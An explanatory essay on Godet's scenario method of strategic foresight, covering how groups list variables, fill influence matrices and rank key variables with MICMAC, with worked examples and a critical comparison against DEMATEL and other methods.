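# The Godet method of foresight: from interviews to key variables

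## Godet's scenario method and how it lists variables in group work

The scenario method, or Godet method, is a procedure for thinking about the long-term future of an industry, a company, a public service or a region. The French econometrician Michel Godet put it together in the 1970s. A group of people who know the subject describe it as a system. They list its variables, meaning the broad themes that influence its future or depend on it, and record which variables act on which. They use this record to pick out the key variables, the few on which the future most depends, and build several scenarios around them. Godet defines a scenario as the description of a future situation together with a coherent path to it from the present.

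The method belongs to *la prospective*, the French school of foresight, which explores several possible futures to guide present action. English has no exact word for *prospective*. In *Future memories*, Godet (2010) settles on "strategic foresight" because he thinks "foresight" alone leaves out an essential element, the deliberate building of a project to bring about a desired future.

### Projection, forecast and prospective

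Godet blames many forecasting errors on muddled vocabulary. He defines his terms in *Prospective* (Godet, 1983), a report written to introduce decision-makers to the subject. A projection extends a past trend into the future, either unchanged or with a change of direction that the analyst assumes. It becomes a forecast only when the analyst attaches a probability to it. A forecast estimates, with some degree of confidence, how a quantity will develop by a given date, usually from past figures. Exploratory prospective surveys possible futures, meaning the scenarios that are not improbable given the influence of the past and the conflicting projects of different actors.

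An analyst who extends the last decade's trend in French pork consumption to 2035 has made a projection. If she adds that consumption has a 70% chance of being between two figures, she has made a forecast. A study in la prospective would instead describe, for example, one future in which the public rejects intensive pig farming and another in which farmers and the public reach a settlement, and would work out what could lead to each. Once a scenario exists, Godet is happy for analysts to put numbers on it with ordinary forecasting techniques.

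Godet was impatient with forecasting, which he argued had flourished when it was easiest and least necessary. National product was growing by about 5% a year, nearly everything else moved with it, and time was the best "explanatory" variable available. In 1972, French energy decisions were still based on the expectation that oil prices would fall gradually until 1980–1985. Econometric models were of little help after the 1973 oil shock because they relied on past relationships between measurable quantities, and breaks in those relationships came from factors the models left out, such as the plans of governments and firms or shifts in opinion.

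A forecaster can predict something that does not happen, rule out something that does, or fail to ask the right question and so leave out of the study the factor that will decide the outcome. The last error worried Godet in particular. He thought it very common, and compared it to a drunkard looking for his key under the street lamp because that is where the light is. The long list of variables at the start of the scenario method makes most sense as a precaution against this error, because the later mathematics cannot identify a key variable that nobody put on the list.

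### From Berger to Godet

The philosopher Gaston Berger gave the school its name and its outlook. The word *prospective* is older, and Cazes traces it to 1456 in *Sur les origines du mot "prospective"*. According to Durance (2012), in *La prospective*, Berger began to set out his ideas in 1955, when he was director-general of higher education at the French education ministry. For him, being *prospectif* meant seeing that there is a future to make, with some of its main lines already drawn and many possibilities still open. He died in November 1960, leaving an attitude more than a procedure. Pierre Massé, who headed the state planning commission from 1959, saw in it a way out of the determinism of ordinary forecasting, but found its form and substance "imperfectly defined". Durance (2012), in the lecture slides *De Gaston Berger à la Datar*, calls Berger the designer of la prospective, Massé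 its translator, and Jérôme Monod of DATAR, the state agency for regional planning, its developer.

The first formal method came out of DATAR. Between late 1968 and early 1971, a team at the planning firm OTAM wrote scenarios for the agency about France around the year 2000. DATAR's *Bilan d'une expérience prospective* (1977), the team's own review of its work, lists three "contrasted" scenarios (a France of 100 million inhabitants, a France crowded onto its coasts, and farming without land). It also lists one that carried existing trends forward, which was published as the "scenario of the unacceptable". The team began with very little method. It set up separate workshops, each working on its own scenario, and drew general rules from the experience afterwards. In 1969 it judged the contents of the three contrasted scenarios too superficial because it lacked information.

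Godet's version keeps several of its terms. The "base" is the present situation, which the team explicitly described as a system of linked and moving elements rather than an inventory of everything known. The "path" leads away from the base, and the "images" are the states of society at points along the way. Looking back in the review after nearly ten years, the team thought its early work had suffered from "technicism", a habit of mistaking the instruments for the reality under study. It suspected that many other foresight teams shared this fault, which anyone about to fill in a matrix might want to keep in mind.

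Godet started in 1971 as an econometrician at the French atomic energy commission, where he built models of the country's long-term energy needs. He recalls that he soon realised forecasting was in crisis. Between 1972 and 1974 he and J. C. Duperrin devised MICMAC there, a procedure for ranking variables that takes indirect influence into account. From 1974 to 1979 he ran the foresight department of the consultancy SEMA, and most of the scenario method dates from those years. Godet credits OTAM with the first scenario method in France and says that colleagues at SEMA had already extended it from geography to industry in a study of chemicals and agriculture. He later moved to the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers in Paris, and his 1985 manual became the school's standard text. Polère (2012), in *La prospective*, complained that the ideas and methods of French foresight had hardly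 changed since the late 1980s, which means that the older texts are a fair guide to later practice.

The French school also holds that the people who will use a study must produce it themselves, which is why so much of the method takes place in meetings. The specialist accompanies them and supplies the tools, but the list of variables has to come from the group. Durance contrasts this with what he calls the American style, in which a futurist hands the client a finished picture of the future and the client need not care how it was made. He is an advocate of the French school and probably oversimplifies American practice.

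### The order of the stages

In the 1983 text Godet divides the scenario method into three phases.

1. Building the base. The group delimits the system, lists its variables, records the links between them and finds the essential ones. It then looks back at how those variables have developed, and sets out what each important actor wants and what means it has of influencing the others.
2. Building the scenarios. The group frames hypotheses about whatever remains uncertain, uses experts' probabilities to choose a few combinations of them, and describes the path from the present to each end state, usually by way of intermediate dates.
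3. Choosing a strategy. The organisation compares the actions open to it under the different scenarios and draws up a plan.

Key variables appear early, in the middle of the first phase. Godet states that the method's first aim is to identify them, because a group cannot study several dozen variables in depth and has to choose which ones to focus on. The actors who matter are mostly those with some influence over the key variables. The scenarios then follow the most probable course of those variables under different hypotheses about what the actors will do. An error in selecting the variables would therefore affect all the later steps.

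Accounts of the method divide the sequence into stages slightly differently. Arcade, Godet and colleagues, in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, a chapter in a handbook of futures research, treat the study of actors as a separate stage and place strategy after it. They also treat the tools as modules that a team can rearrange or skip. Chaib, Macombe and Thomopoulos (2022), in *Adapting a participatory modelling method to forecast food system scenarios*, extend the phase of "constructing the base" to include a first set of scenarios, which they form by combining the modalities of the key variables (the values or states each variable can take). They add that teams often do not carry out the complete method, because it is so large. A study that claims to follow Godet may well contain only the first phase.

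### Drawing up the list

In Godet's method, a group defines the system by listing its variables. The list should be as complete as the group can make it, including variables that nobody can measure. Godet warns against dropping a technical, economic or political factor because it has no effect on the subject today, since it might change the subject's course in twenty years. He also warns against widening the boundary until every study becomes a study of the whole world. He gives no rule for where to set the boundary between these extremes.

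Godet mentions interviews with specialists, brainstorming and checklists as ways to collect variables. Besides the group's own meetings, Arcade and his co-authors recommend open interviews with experts, which the interviewer does not steer, and further interviews with professionals who know the main players well. The group then reviews the list, adds what is missing, merges some variables, splits others and drops a few, so that those left are of a comparable kind. The final list should not normally exceed 80 variables.

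Actual lists are shorter than that limit. The group that studied French nuclear energy at the atomic energy commission in 1972 chose 51 variables. A United Nations project on the future of an African country, which Arcade and colleagues use as their illustration, had 65, including "demographic growth", "youth of population", "absence of population policy", "quality of education systems" and "negative image of Africa". The first three are closely related, and another group might have merged them. That would have changed the matrix, since each variable gets its own row and column and can have its own links, so the decision to merge or split variables affects the ranking.

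The group also sorts the variables into internal ones, which describe the subject itself, and external ones, which describe its surroundings. In a study of pig farming, the number of farms would be internal and the world price of cereals external. Some teams use three classes (the internal system, its specific context and the global environment), and the method doesn't depend on the exact division. Sorting the variables helps the group find gaps in the list, for example when it has forty technical variables and no political ones. Later, it also lets the group see how strongly the surroundings affect the subject.

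Each variable then gets an entry in a glossary. The entry contains the following:

- a definition, from the group's point of view;
- the problems that the variable raises;
- how it has developed in the past and, where possible, how it may develop;
- any breaks in the trend that people assume, hope for or fear.

Variable names should be simple and clear to people outside the group. The group defines the variables largely to agree on what they mean before debating the links between them. Two people may both accept "social acceptability" as a variable, but if one is thinking of a new pig farm's neighbours and the other of supermarket shoppers, they will disagree about what it influences without knowing why. The glossary stays open until the end of the study, so the group can rewrite a definition after a dispute over a link.

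Arcade and his co-authors describe the inventory as the least formal stage of structural analysis and as crucial to the rest, which seems right. They admit that experts who dominate a group can strongly bias its results. To counter this, they recommend drawing members from many disciplines, inviting outside speakers for fields in which the group is weak, and having a steering committee check the finished list for gaps. These precautions are sensible, but they all add more people's judgement, and no calculation at this stage would flag a missing variable.

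### Filling the matrix

Structural analysis is Godet's name for the next operation: recording in a square matrix which variables act on which, and reading the system's structure from the result. Every variable has one row and one column. The cell where row *i* meets column *j*, written *a*<sub>*ij*</sub>, holds the group's answer to one question, whether variable *i* acts directly on variable *j*. In the simplest version

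*a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 if *i* acts directly on *j*, and *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 0 if it does not.

The order matters, since the price of feed may affect the number of farms without being affected by it. The diagonal, which pairs each variable with itself, stays empty. The group works row by row, pairing one variable with each of the others before moving on to the next.

Many groups also grade the links as 1 (weak), 2 (average) or 3 (strong), leaving a cell empty for 0. They can mark a link as "potential" when it has little effect today but might have more in a different context. Godet's example is new technology in industry and agriculture, whose influence may be slight now but large later. The group can then run the analysis with and without the potential links to see whether the ranking changes.

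Before the group accepts a link from *i* to *j*, Godet wants it to put three questions to itself:

- Does *i* really act on *j*, or does *j* act on *i*?
- Does *i* act on *j* at all, or does some third variable act on both and make them move together?
- Is the action direct, or does it pass through another variable on the list?

If a group sees influence in both directions, the handbook chapter advises it to keep the more direct or more practical link, and to enter both only as a last resort. The question about a common cause reflects the familiar difference between correlation and causation. Groups probably find the last question the hardest to apply consistently. In an invented example, a group studying pork lists the price of feed, production costs and the retail price of pork. Someone proposes a link from the price of feed to the retail price. More expensive feed does make pork more expensive,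 but it does so by raising the farmer's production costs, which are already on the list. The group therefore enters a 1 from feed to costs and a 1 from costs to the retail price, and rejects the link from feed to the retail price.

| Row acts on column | Price of feed | Production costs | Retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of feed | – | 1 | 0 |
| Production costs | 0 | – | 1 |
| Retail price | 0 | 0 | – |

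MICMAC later recovers the influence of feed on the retail price by following chains of links through the matrix. If the group had also entered a direct link between the two, the same influence would count twice. Whether a link is "direct" depends on which variables are on the list. If the group had left out production costs, the link from feed to the retail price would have passed all three questions.

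Chaib and colleagues describe this step differently, saying that participants in the classic method agree on the relationships between variables "whether they are direct or indirect". Both texts that Godet wrote or co-wrote restrict the matrix to direct links. This version is the coherent one, since the later calculation supplies the indirect links. Some workshops may be less strict in practice than the handbooks prescribe.

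As a check on the whole matrix, Arcade and his co-authors say experience suggests that about 20% of cells filled is a satisfactory average. With 50 variables, that is roughly ten outgoing links for each. They expect a higher share in the blocks that link variables of the same class, especially within the internal system. They give no reason for the figure other than experience. A plausible reading is that a much fuller matrix means the group has included indirect links, while a much emptier one means it has listed variables that have little to do with each other.

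The advice for the meeting is that no more than 12 people should fill in the matrix together, because in larger groups the discussion drags and the quality of the work suffers. A group of more than 20 should split in two. Everyone first works through about five variables together, so that both halves judge links by the same standard. Each half then fills in the links within its own block of variables, and the full group reassembles for the links between blocks. Chaib and her co-authors describe a variant with, for example, three groups of ten. Each group reaches its own consensus, the researchers combine the matrices into one, and all the participants discuss the combined matrix and make the final decisions on it.

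Godet values these sessions for more than the numbers they produce. Going through every pair forces the group to consider links it would not otherwise have thought of, and the debate gives its members a common language.

### The classic method and the adapted method

In the classic method described so far, groups of stakeholders agree on the variables and on their links. Romy Lynn Chaib, Catherine Macombe and Rallou Thomopoulos write that the participants themselves provide the variables, with their final names, once they have reached a consensus. The group may merge two variables that mean the same thing, but nobody codes interview transcripts. Some recent work on food systems uses an adapted method, which the same three researchers worked out in 2021 and 2022. In this version, researchers take phrases from interview transcripts, sort them into concepts, and group the concepts into variables.

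The three researchers were studying the future of the French pork industry and had planned to use the classic method. They adapted it because the Covid-19 pandemic, which reached France in early 2020, ruled out face-to-face group sessions. They could still delimit the system, which takes little more than conversations with individuals, but participants could not agree on links and modalities without talking to each other.

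The team considered holding the same sessions by video call but decided against it. People's schedules were harder to coordinate than they seemed, because they had children at home and spent more hours on calls with colleagues. Participants also cancel a video call at the last minute far more readily than a trip they have already arranged. Poor connections would make the meetings longer and concentration harder, and people tend to feel less involved in large remote meetings. The researchers therefore interviewed stakeholders one at a time by video. They also used documents about the industry, treating each one as another interview.

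This created a problem that the classic method does not have. Twenty people interviewed separately use different words for the same thing and never settle on one, so somebody else has to choose. The researchers did this by working from phrases to variables. *Structuring ontologies from natural language for collaborative scenario modeling in agri-food systems*, a companion paper from the same team, confirms that they grouped the words by hand and found it very time-consuming. From here on, a "criterion" is a phrase exactly as it appears in a source (the team often writes "sub-concept"), and a "source" is one transcript or one document.

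| | Classic method | Adapted method |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Group discussion, prepared by interviews | Individual interviews and documents |
| Who names the variables | The participants, by consensus | The researchers, from the wording of the sources |
| Who decides on the links | The participants, pair by pair | The researchers, from the influences that each source states |
| Where disagreements meet | In the room | In the researchers' merging of the sources |

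The change has advantages. Alone with an interviewer, people trust the conversation more, organise their views in their own way, and may voice unpopular opinions they would have kept to themselves in front of competitors or customers. Godet had warned that groups of experts lean towards conformity, and that the correct view is often a minority one.

The drawbacks are at least as clear, and Chaib and colleagues acknowledge them. A variable that only one or two people mention in separate interviews might have proved crucial if a group had discussed it at length. The participants also lose the shared vision of the future that consensus-building can produce, which was one of the team's two reasons for choosing Godet's method. The other reason, that systematic combination can yield scenarios nobody had predicted, still applies. The adapted method departs considerably from Durance's principle that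 the users of a study should be its producers, since the researchers now decide how to name and link the variables instead of the stakeholders. The team nevertheless expects the method to remain in use after the pandemic, because heavier workloads and the difficulty of travel were already making it harder to bring stakeholders together.

### How much weight the method texts can bear

Handbooks and reports of this kind are good evidence of what practitioners are told to do, but they offer much less evidence on whether doing it leads to a better choice of variables. Godet reports that teams had carried out more than 30 such studies "with success" in about ten years, on subjects from shipbuilding in Portugal to cosmetics and the Bank of France. He credits them with livelier strategic discussion inside firms, more flexibility in the face of uncertainty, and some choices reoriented in the light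 of the future. These benefits may well be real, but Godet invented the method and is reporting on his own practice, and he does not compare the results with those of firms that used another method or none.

Godet's standard of success also makes failure hard to detect. He writes that a method is good and useful from the moment it improves coherence and stimulates the imagination. He considers accuracy a poor test because a warning that people act on may prevent what it predicted. That is a fair point about forecasts, but it leaves an outsider with little to check. His later statements are similarly modest. In 2010 he wrote that he did not claim the tools resembled the calculations of the physical sciences. Raffalli (1998), in *Predicting the future or the 'prospective' method*, summarised a seminar of his with the remark that the method's value is "essentially of an investigative nature".

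Arcade and colleagues come closest to giving a performance figure. They say that around 80% of the results of a structural analysis confirm what the group already thought, which they take as a partial validation of the method. The remaining 20% is counterintuitive, and they call it the method's main added value. Because they count both agreement and disagreement with intuition in the method's favour, the split cannot show whether the surprising results are insights or artefacts of how the group filled in the matrix. They also concede, following Godet, that a group can make collective mistakes even when its members agree.

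The limits of 80 variables and 12 participants and the target of 20% of cells are also rules of thumb from people who had run many such groups, and a newcomer would be sensible to follow them. None rests on a trial in which two groups independently listed the variables of the same system and then compared their lists.

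## Ranking variables by direct and indirect influence

To shortlist the several dozen variables in a completed matrix, Godet ranks them in two ways and compares the results. He first counts the links that leave and reach each variable, then counts the chains that those links form.

### Direct influence and dependence

A variable's direct influence is the sum of its row in the matrix, and its direct dependence is the sum of its column:

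influence of *i* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub>  and  dependence of *j* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

If the cells hold only 0 and 1, these sums are the number of variables that a variable acts on and the number that act on it. If the group has graded the links, a strong link adds 3 instead of 1.

In an invented system of five variables, A acts on B; B acts on C; C acts on A, D and E; D acts on A and E; and E acts on A.

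| Row acts on column | A | B | C | D | E | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Dependence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

C ranks first for direct influence and D second, while A, B and E tie for last. B is the only variable that acts on C, but a group that stopped at this ranking would probably drop B because it has only one link out and one link in.

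Godet describes the same situation on a larger scale. Two blocks of variables are independent except for a bridge: the first block acts on *a*, *a* acts on *b*, *b* acts on *c*, and *c* dominates the second block. Judged by row and column sums, *a* and *c* stand out and *b* looks negligible, although the first block influences the second only through *b*. He calls variables like *b* "hidden".

### Counting chains with powers of the matrix

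Multiplying the matrix by itself reveals hidden variables. If *M* is the matrix, each cell of its square is

(*M*²)<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *a*<sub>*ik*</sub> *a*<sub>*kj*</sub>.

Each product in the sum equals 1 only if *i* acts on *k* and *k* acts on *j*, so the cell is the number of two-link chains from *i* to *j*. Likewise, each cell of *M*<sup>*n*</sup> is the number of *n*-link chains from one variable to another. Its row sums give the number of chains that start from each variable, and its column sums give the number that end at each variable.

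In a small system, a shortcut for counting the chains of a given length from a variable is to add up the chains one link shorter that start from the variables it acts on. C acts on A, D and E, which have 1, 2 and 1 outgoing links, so C has 4 chains of length two. B acts only on C, which has 3 outgoing links, so B has 3 such chains.

| Length of chain | A | B | C | D | E | Order of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
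| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | C, D, then A, B and E level |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | C, B, D, then A and E level |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | B and C level, then A, D, E |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | C, then A, B and D level, then E |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 4 | C, D, B, then A and E level |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 4 | C, B, D, A, E |
| 7 | 11 | 15 | 18 | 10 | 6 | C, B, A, D, E |
| 8 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 17 | 11 | C, B, D, A, E |

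B rises from joint last to second once the count includes chains of two links. The order keeps changing until length eight, after which it remains C, B, D, A, E. It first reaches this order at length six, but A passes D at length seven.

The final order comes from the matrix's leading eigenvector, *v*. After many multiplications, every variable's count grows by nearly the same factor at each step, so the proportions between the counts approach those in *v*, which satisfies *Mv* = *λv*, where *λ* is the growth factor. In this system *λ* is the positive solution of *λ*⁵ = (*λ* + 1)², about 1.43. If E's value is set at 1, the others are 2.90 for C, 2.03 for B, 1.70 for D and 1.43 for A.

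MICMAC (*Matrice d'Impacts Croisés – Multiplication Appliquée à un Classement*, roughly "cross-impact matrix: multiplication applied to a ranking") automates this procedure. The program repeatedly multiplies the matrix by itself, ranks the variables by row sums for indirect influence and by column sums for indirect dependence, and shows the group how each ranking differs from the direct one. A computer is necessary because a matrix with several dozen variables can contain millions of chains and loops. Arcade and colleagues report that the ranking generally becomes stable once it includes chains of four or five links, so the software stops at the ninth power.

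Published accounts differ on what MICMAC adds up. According to Arcade and colleagues, the final matrix counts all chains of up to *n* links, which would mean adding the successive powers together. *Indirect Influences* (Díaz, 2009) and *Indirect Influences in International Trade* (2014) define the method as a single power, usually the fourth or fifth. In the five-variable system, the fifth power alone ranks D above B, whereas adding the powers gives the order C, B, D, A, E from length three onwards. Adding the powers smooths out swings in the ranking, so a report of a MICMAC study ought to state which version the team used.

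### The influence-dependence chart

The group can now plot each variable as a point, with dependence on the horizontal axis and influence on the vertical. Two lines through the middle of the points, for example at average dependence and average influence, divide the chart into four sectors.

- **Driving variables** (high influence, low dependence) condition the rest of the system. Many belong to its surroundings, so the people inside it usually cannot control them.
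- **Relay variables** (high influence, high dependence) are unstable. Any action on them spreads to other variables and comes back to them, and may strengthen or cancel the original push.
- **Result variables** (low influence, high dependence) change mainly because driving and relay variables change.
- **Autonomous variables** (low influence, low dependence) have few connections with the rest. Some are heavy trends that continue regardless.

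Arcade and colleagues subdivide the relay variables. Those near the diagonal are "stakes", over which the main actors are likely to fight. Those below it, which are more dependent than influential, are "targets" that a deliberate policy might move in a chosen direction. Arcade and colleagues also interpret the shape of the whole cloud of points. If the points lie close to the two axes, forming an L, the system has clear causes and clear results, and its response to a change is fairly predictable. If they spread along the diagonal, many variables are both causes and results, and the response is much harder to anticipate. The African country in their illustration had a cloud of this second kind.

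The five-variable system averages 1.6 links and 2.2 two-link chains per variable. These averages divide the variables into the following sectors.

| Variable | Sector by direct links | Sector by two-link chains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Result | Result |
| B | Autonomous | Relay |
| C | Driving | Driving |
| D | Driving | Autonomous |
| E | Result | Autonomous |

### Two meanings of "key variable"

For Godet, the variables that best explain how the system will develop are the driving variables, which condition everything else, and the relay variables, which deserve "particular attention" because they are unstable. The adapted method of Chaib, Macombe and Thomopoulos reserves the term "key variable" for those above average in both influence and dependence, so only relay variables qualify.

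On two-link chains, Godet would keep B and C, while the adapted method would keep only B. C has at least as many outgoing chains as any other variable at every length in the table, but the adapted method drops it because little acts on it. In a study of French pork, the adapted method could easily drop the world price of cereals for the same reason. That price affects feed costs throughout the industry, but French pig farmers have almost no effect on it.

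The narrower definition has the advantage of focusing on relay variables, which stakeholders can influence, whereas they can only adapt to the price of cereals. But scenarios should also prepare people for what they cannot control. Godet's definition suits that purpose better, because a set built only on relay variables could leave out the most important outside shock. A team using the narrower definition should at least include the driving variables as background conditions for the scenarios.

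The narrower definition is also more sensitive to chain length, because a variable has to meet two thresholds at once. The adapted method calculates indirect links differently, but its threshold can be applied to the chain counts above. No variable passes for direct links, B passes at length two, and A, B and C all pass at length three. None passes at lengths four and five, the usual choices for MICMAC. From length six onward, only B passes.

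Another weakness of averages is that they depend on which other variables are on the list. If the group adds a sixth variable with no links, the average for two-link chains falls from 2.2 to about 1.8. D, which has 2 outgoing chains, then moves from the autonomous sector to the driving one, even though its own links haven't changed.

### The 1972 nuclear study

The best-known example of a hidden variable comes from the 1972 study of French nuclear energy, which listed 51 variables. Godet gives the ranks of four of them before and after the multiplication.

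| Variable | Direct rank | MICMAC rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to external effects | 5 | 1 |
| Problems of finding sites for power stations | 32 | 10 |
| Accidental nuclear catastrophe | 26 | 15 |
| Revolutionary invention or technical development | 10 | 29 |

Godet takes the first variable to stand for collective psychology and the reactions of public opinion, whose importance the analysis let the group sense as early as 1972. He writes that the study's result for the second variable revealed, almost ten years in advance, the kind of problems that the state electricity company EDF met at Plogoff. EDF wanted to build a nuclear power station there, at the western tip of Brittany. Residents fought the public inquiry in early 1980, and a new government dropped the project in 1981.

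Siting rose 22 places in the re-ranking because of links that the group had entered, apparently without seeing their indirect effects. Siting did become a serious difficulty for the French nuclear programme, and an analyst who read only the direct ranking would have had little reason to study it.

The example is weak evidence of foresight, though. A high rank means that a variable is well connected. It doesn't show whether or when protests will happen, or whether they will succeed, and the same rank would have fitted a future in which EDF found its sites without trouble. Opposition was also visible by then, since demonstrators had marched against the plants at Fessenheim and Bugey in 1971. The group knew enough to list both variables and had already ranked sensitivity to external effects fifth out of 51.

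The selection of examples is also a problem, because Godet shows only 4 of the 51 variables and published this account in 1983, when Plogoff was already well known in France. A fair test would check which variables in the 1972 MICMAC top ten turned out to matter, and do the same for the top ten of the direct ranking. If the MICMAC list did better, that would support the multiplication. The four examples show only that multiplication can change a ranking a great deal.

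The United Nations study of an African country allows a fuller comparison, because Arcade and colleagues print both rankings for all 65 variables. Some variables move a long way between the direct ranking and the indirect ranking produced by MICMAC. "Civil society's degree of expression" rises from 13th to 5th and the quality of state intervention from 8th to 2nd, while poor land management falls from 27th to 47th. But "economic management capacity" is first in both rankings, and the two top tens differ by only one variable, with civil society's degree of expression replacing inadequate agricultural policies, which fall from 6th to 17th.

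### When the ranking does not settle

MICMAC needs the ranking of variables to eventually stop changing. Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, point out that Godet and Duperrin assumed this without proving it. They add that later users have rarely checked it, and that it is not always clear whether the procedure is meant for a matrix of zeros and ones or a graded one.

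MICMAC can fail in two ways. The first occurs when the links form no loops, because every chain eventually ends and the higher powers of the matrix contain only zeros. Díaz illustrates this with variables in a single line, each acting on the next. With three or four variables and the fourth power, MICMAC gives every variable an influence of zero, including the one that starts the sequence.

The ranking can also fail by alternating forever. Suppose A acts on B and C, and both act back on A. The counts for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1 for direct links, 2, 2 and 2 for paths of two links, 4, 2 and 2 for paths of three, and 4, 4 and 4 for paths of four. A leads at every odd power of the matrix and ties with the others at every even one, because every loop has an even number of links. The ranking is sure to settle if each variable can reach every other and the lengths of the loops have no common divisor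 above 1. The five-variable system has loops of three, four and five links, so its ranking settles.

Jodlbauer, Tripathi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of cross impact matrices*, confirm that a stable ranking does not always exist, and find that having more direct links lowers the risk of instability. Matrices with no stable ranking should therefore be rare at the density that Arcade and colleagues recommend. Jodlbauer and colleagues advise managers who face an unstable matrix to add more links, because they assume the first version was incomplete. This seems risky, because a group that adds links until the ranking settles may include some that do not reflect real influences in the industry.

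### Single cells, grades and signs

A stable ranking can still depend on one doubtful judgement. Every loop in the five-variable system passes through the link from B to C. If the group had left that cell empty, the longest chain would have four links (C to D to E to A to B), and the fifth power of the matrix would be all zeros.

Adding a cell can distort the ranking just as much. Suppose the group records a direct link from A to C, although A acts on C only through B. Godet's question about intermediate variables is meant to prevent this error. For paths of length three or more, the order becomes C, A, D, B, E, so A and B have swapped second and fourth place. This ranking stabilises sooner than the correct one did, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the links are right. One cell carries far less weight in a 50-variable matrix than in this five-variable example, but a group that consistently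 misjudges one kind of link will shift many cells in the same direction.

Multiplying the grades raises a similar difficulty, because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 rank the links by strength but the calculation uses them as measured quantities. A chain of four strong links counts for 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 and a chain of four weak ones counts for 1, although the participants never judged the first to be 81 times as important as the second.

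In *Analyzing Cross-impact Matrices for Managerial Decision-making Problems with the DEMATEL Approach*, Tripathi, Bachmann and colleagues reproduce a matrix on urban development that shows how grading influences can change the ranking. Its four variables are a town's attractiveness for recreation, the need for leisure facilities, the use of open spaces and the variety of plant species. In the squared matrix, their influence scores are 29, 24, 35 and 20, which puts the need for leisure facilities third. If every grade is replaced by 1, the scores become 6, 7, 7 and 5, and the need for leisure facilities ties for first with the use of open spaces.

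The meaning of very long chains is also doubtful. In a system of *n* variables, any chain with *n* or more links must visit some variable twice, so the eighth power in the worked example counts chains that loop back on themselves. Such feedback exists, but each link takes time. A change in the price of feed may affect farmers' costs within weeks and the number of farms only after years. MICMAC does not account for these delays, and it counts a chain that would take decades the same as one that would take a month. A group working to a fixed horizon such as 2035 could reasonably doubt whether the longest chains belong in its ranking.

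Finally, the links have no sign, so a subsidy that increases the number of pig farms and a tax that reduces it both get a 1. If one variable affects another through two chains that cancel each other out, MICMAC still counts two influences. The ranking can show that a variable is heavily involved in the system, but not which way any variable will move.

### Other ways to weigh indirect links

Several rival methods start from the same matrix and give long chains less weight. DEMATEL, which Gabus and Fontela developed in the early 1970s, divides every cell by the largest row sum and then adds up all the powers:

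*T* = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = *N*(*I* − *N*)<sup>−1</sup>,

where *N* is the matrix after the division and *I* is the identity matrix. The largest row sum in the five-variable system is 3, so a direct link counts for a third, a two-link chain for a ninth, and so on. Díaz proposes another discount in his own method, PWP. It divides the number of chains of *k* links by *k*! (1, 2, 6, 24 and so on) and multiplies it by a parameter raised to the power *k*. On a simple line of four variables, where MICMAC can return nothing but zeros, PWP ranks the variables in the order in which they act.

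For the worked example the methods give these orders of influence, with Díaz's parameter set at 1:

| Method | Order of influence |
|---|---|
| Direct links | C, D, then A, B and E level |
| MICMAC, final order | C, B, D, A, E |
| DEMATEL | C, D, B, A, E |
| PWP | C, D, B, A, E |

All the indirect methods lift B above A and E, so its hidden importance does not depend on the choice of formula. Its place ahead of D does. In DEMATEL, D scores 1.06 and B 0.92. The order of these two depends on how quickly the weight of a chain falls as it gets longer. If a direct link counted for a half, a two-link chain for a quarter and so on, B would already be ahead, by 2.74 to 2.65. The choice between a third and a half is an assumption about how influence works which few groups will ever have discussed. Larger comparisons point the same way. *Analytical comparison of cross impact steady state, DEMATEL,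 and page rank* finds that the three methods in its title differ notably in the orders they produce, because they start from different assumptions. (PageRank is the formula that Google developed to rank web pages.)

The largest numerical test concerns DEMATEL rather than MICMAC. Tripathi and colleagues generated about 600,000 random matrices of 20 to 100 variables, with 5% to 100% of the cells filled and grades from 1 to 3. They ranked the variables in each matrix by direct links and again by DEMATEL totals, using both influence multiplied by dependence and influence divided by dependence as scores. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from about 0.62 to 0.99 and was lowest in the sparsest matrices.

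They also counted the variables that crossed the line between mainly influential and mainly dependent. Where 5% to 25% of the cells were filled, more than half of the matrices had at least one such variable. Arcade and colleagues' target of 20% is within that range, so indirect links can alter the result of a typical structural analysis. But the changes were mostly small. Fewer than 1% of the matrices had more than a tenth of their variables change sides. Even where the difference was greatest, an average of about 2.5% of variables changed sides, or roughly one in a list of 50. MICMAC gives long chains more weight, so it would probably move more variables. Random matrices also lack the structure of real ones, in which a few variables often have most of the links.

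Other researchers have changed the procedure in different places:

- **ADVIAN**, which Linss and Fried published in 2010, keeps the row and column sums from each successive power and combines them into a total. It can therefore produce a ranking even when the separate powers never settle.
- **Fuzzy MICMAC** lets experts express the strength of a link as a degree between 0 and 1, or in words that the analyst converts into such degrees. Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues (2014) worked on a version of this kind. Fuzzy methods often replace ordinary multiplication with a rule that makes a chain as strong as its weakest link, and the adapted method also has a minimum rule for indirect links. This removes the problem of 81 against 1, but Settanni and colleagues warn that fuzzy powers can oscillate too.
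- *EXIT* drops matrix multiplication and estimates the relative strength of the total relationship between each pair of variables, which gives the group more detail than a single rank per variable.

The *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) defines an "Uncertain MICMAC" in which analysts score each link between 0 and 1, turn every score above a chosen threshold into a 1 and the rest into zeros, and use the average row and column sums to sort the variables into four classes. A theorem shows that every variable falls into exactly one class, but not whether the classes are correct or how much they would change with a different threshold. Because the sorting uses the sums of the thresholded matrix and not of its powers, it cannot find a hidden variable unless the scores already include indirect influence. Settanni and colleagues had objected to a similar practice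 in earlier work, which used the name MICMAC for the four-sector chart alone.

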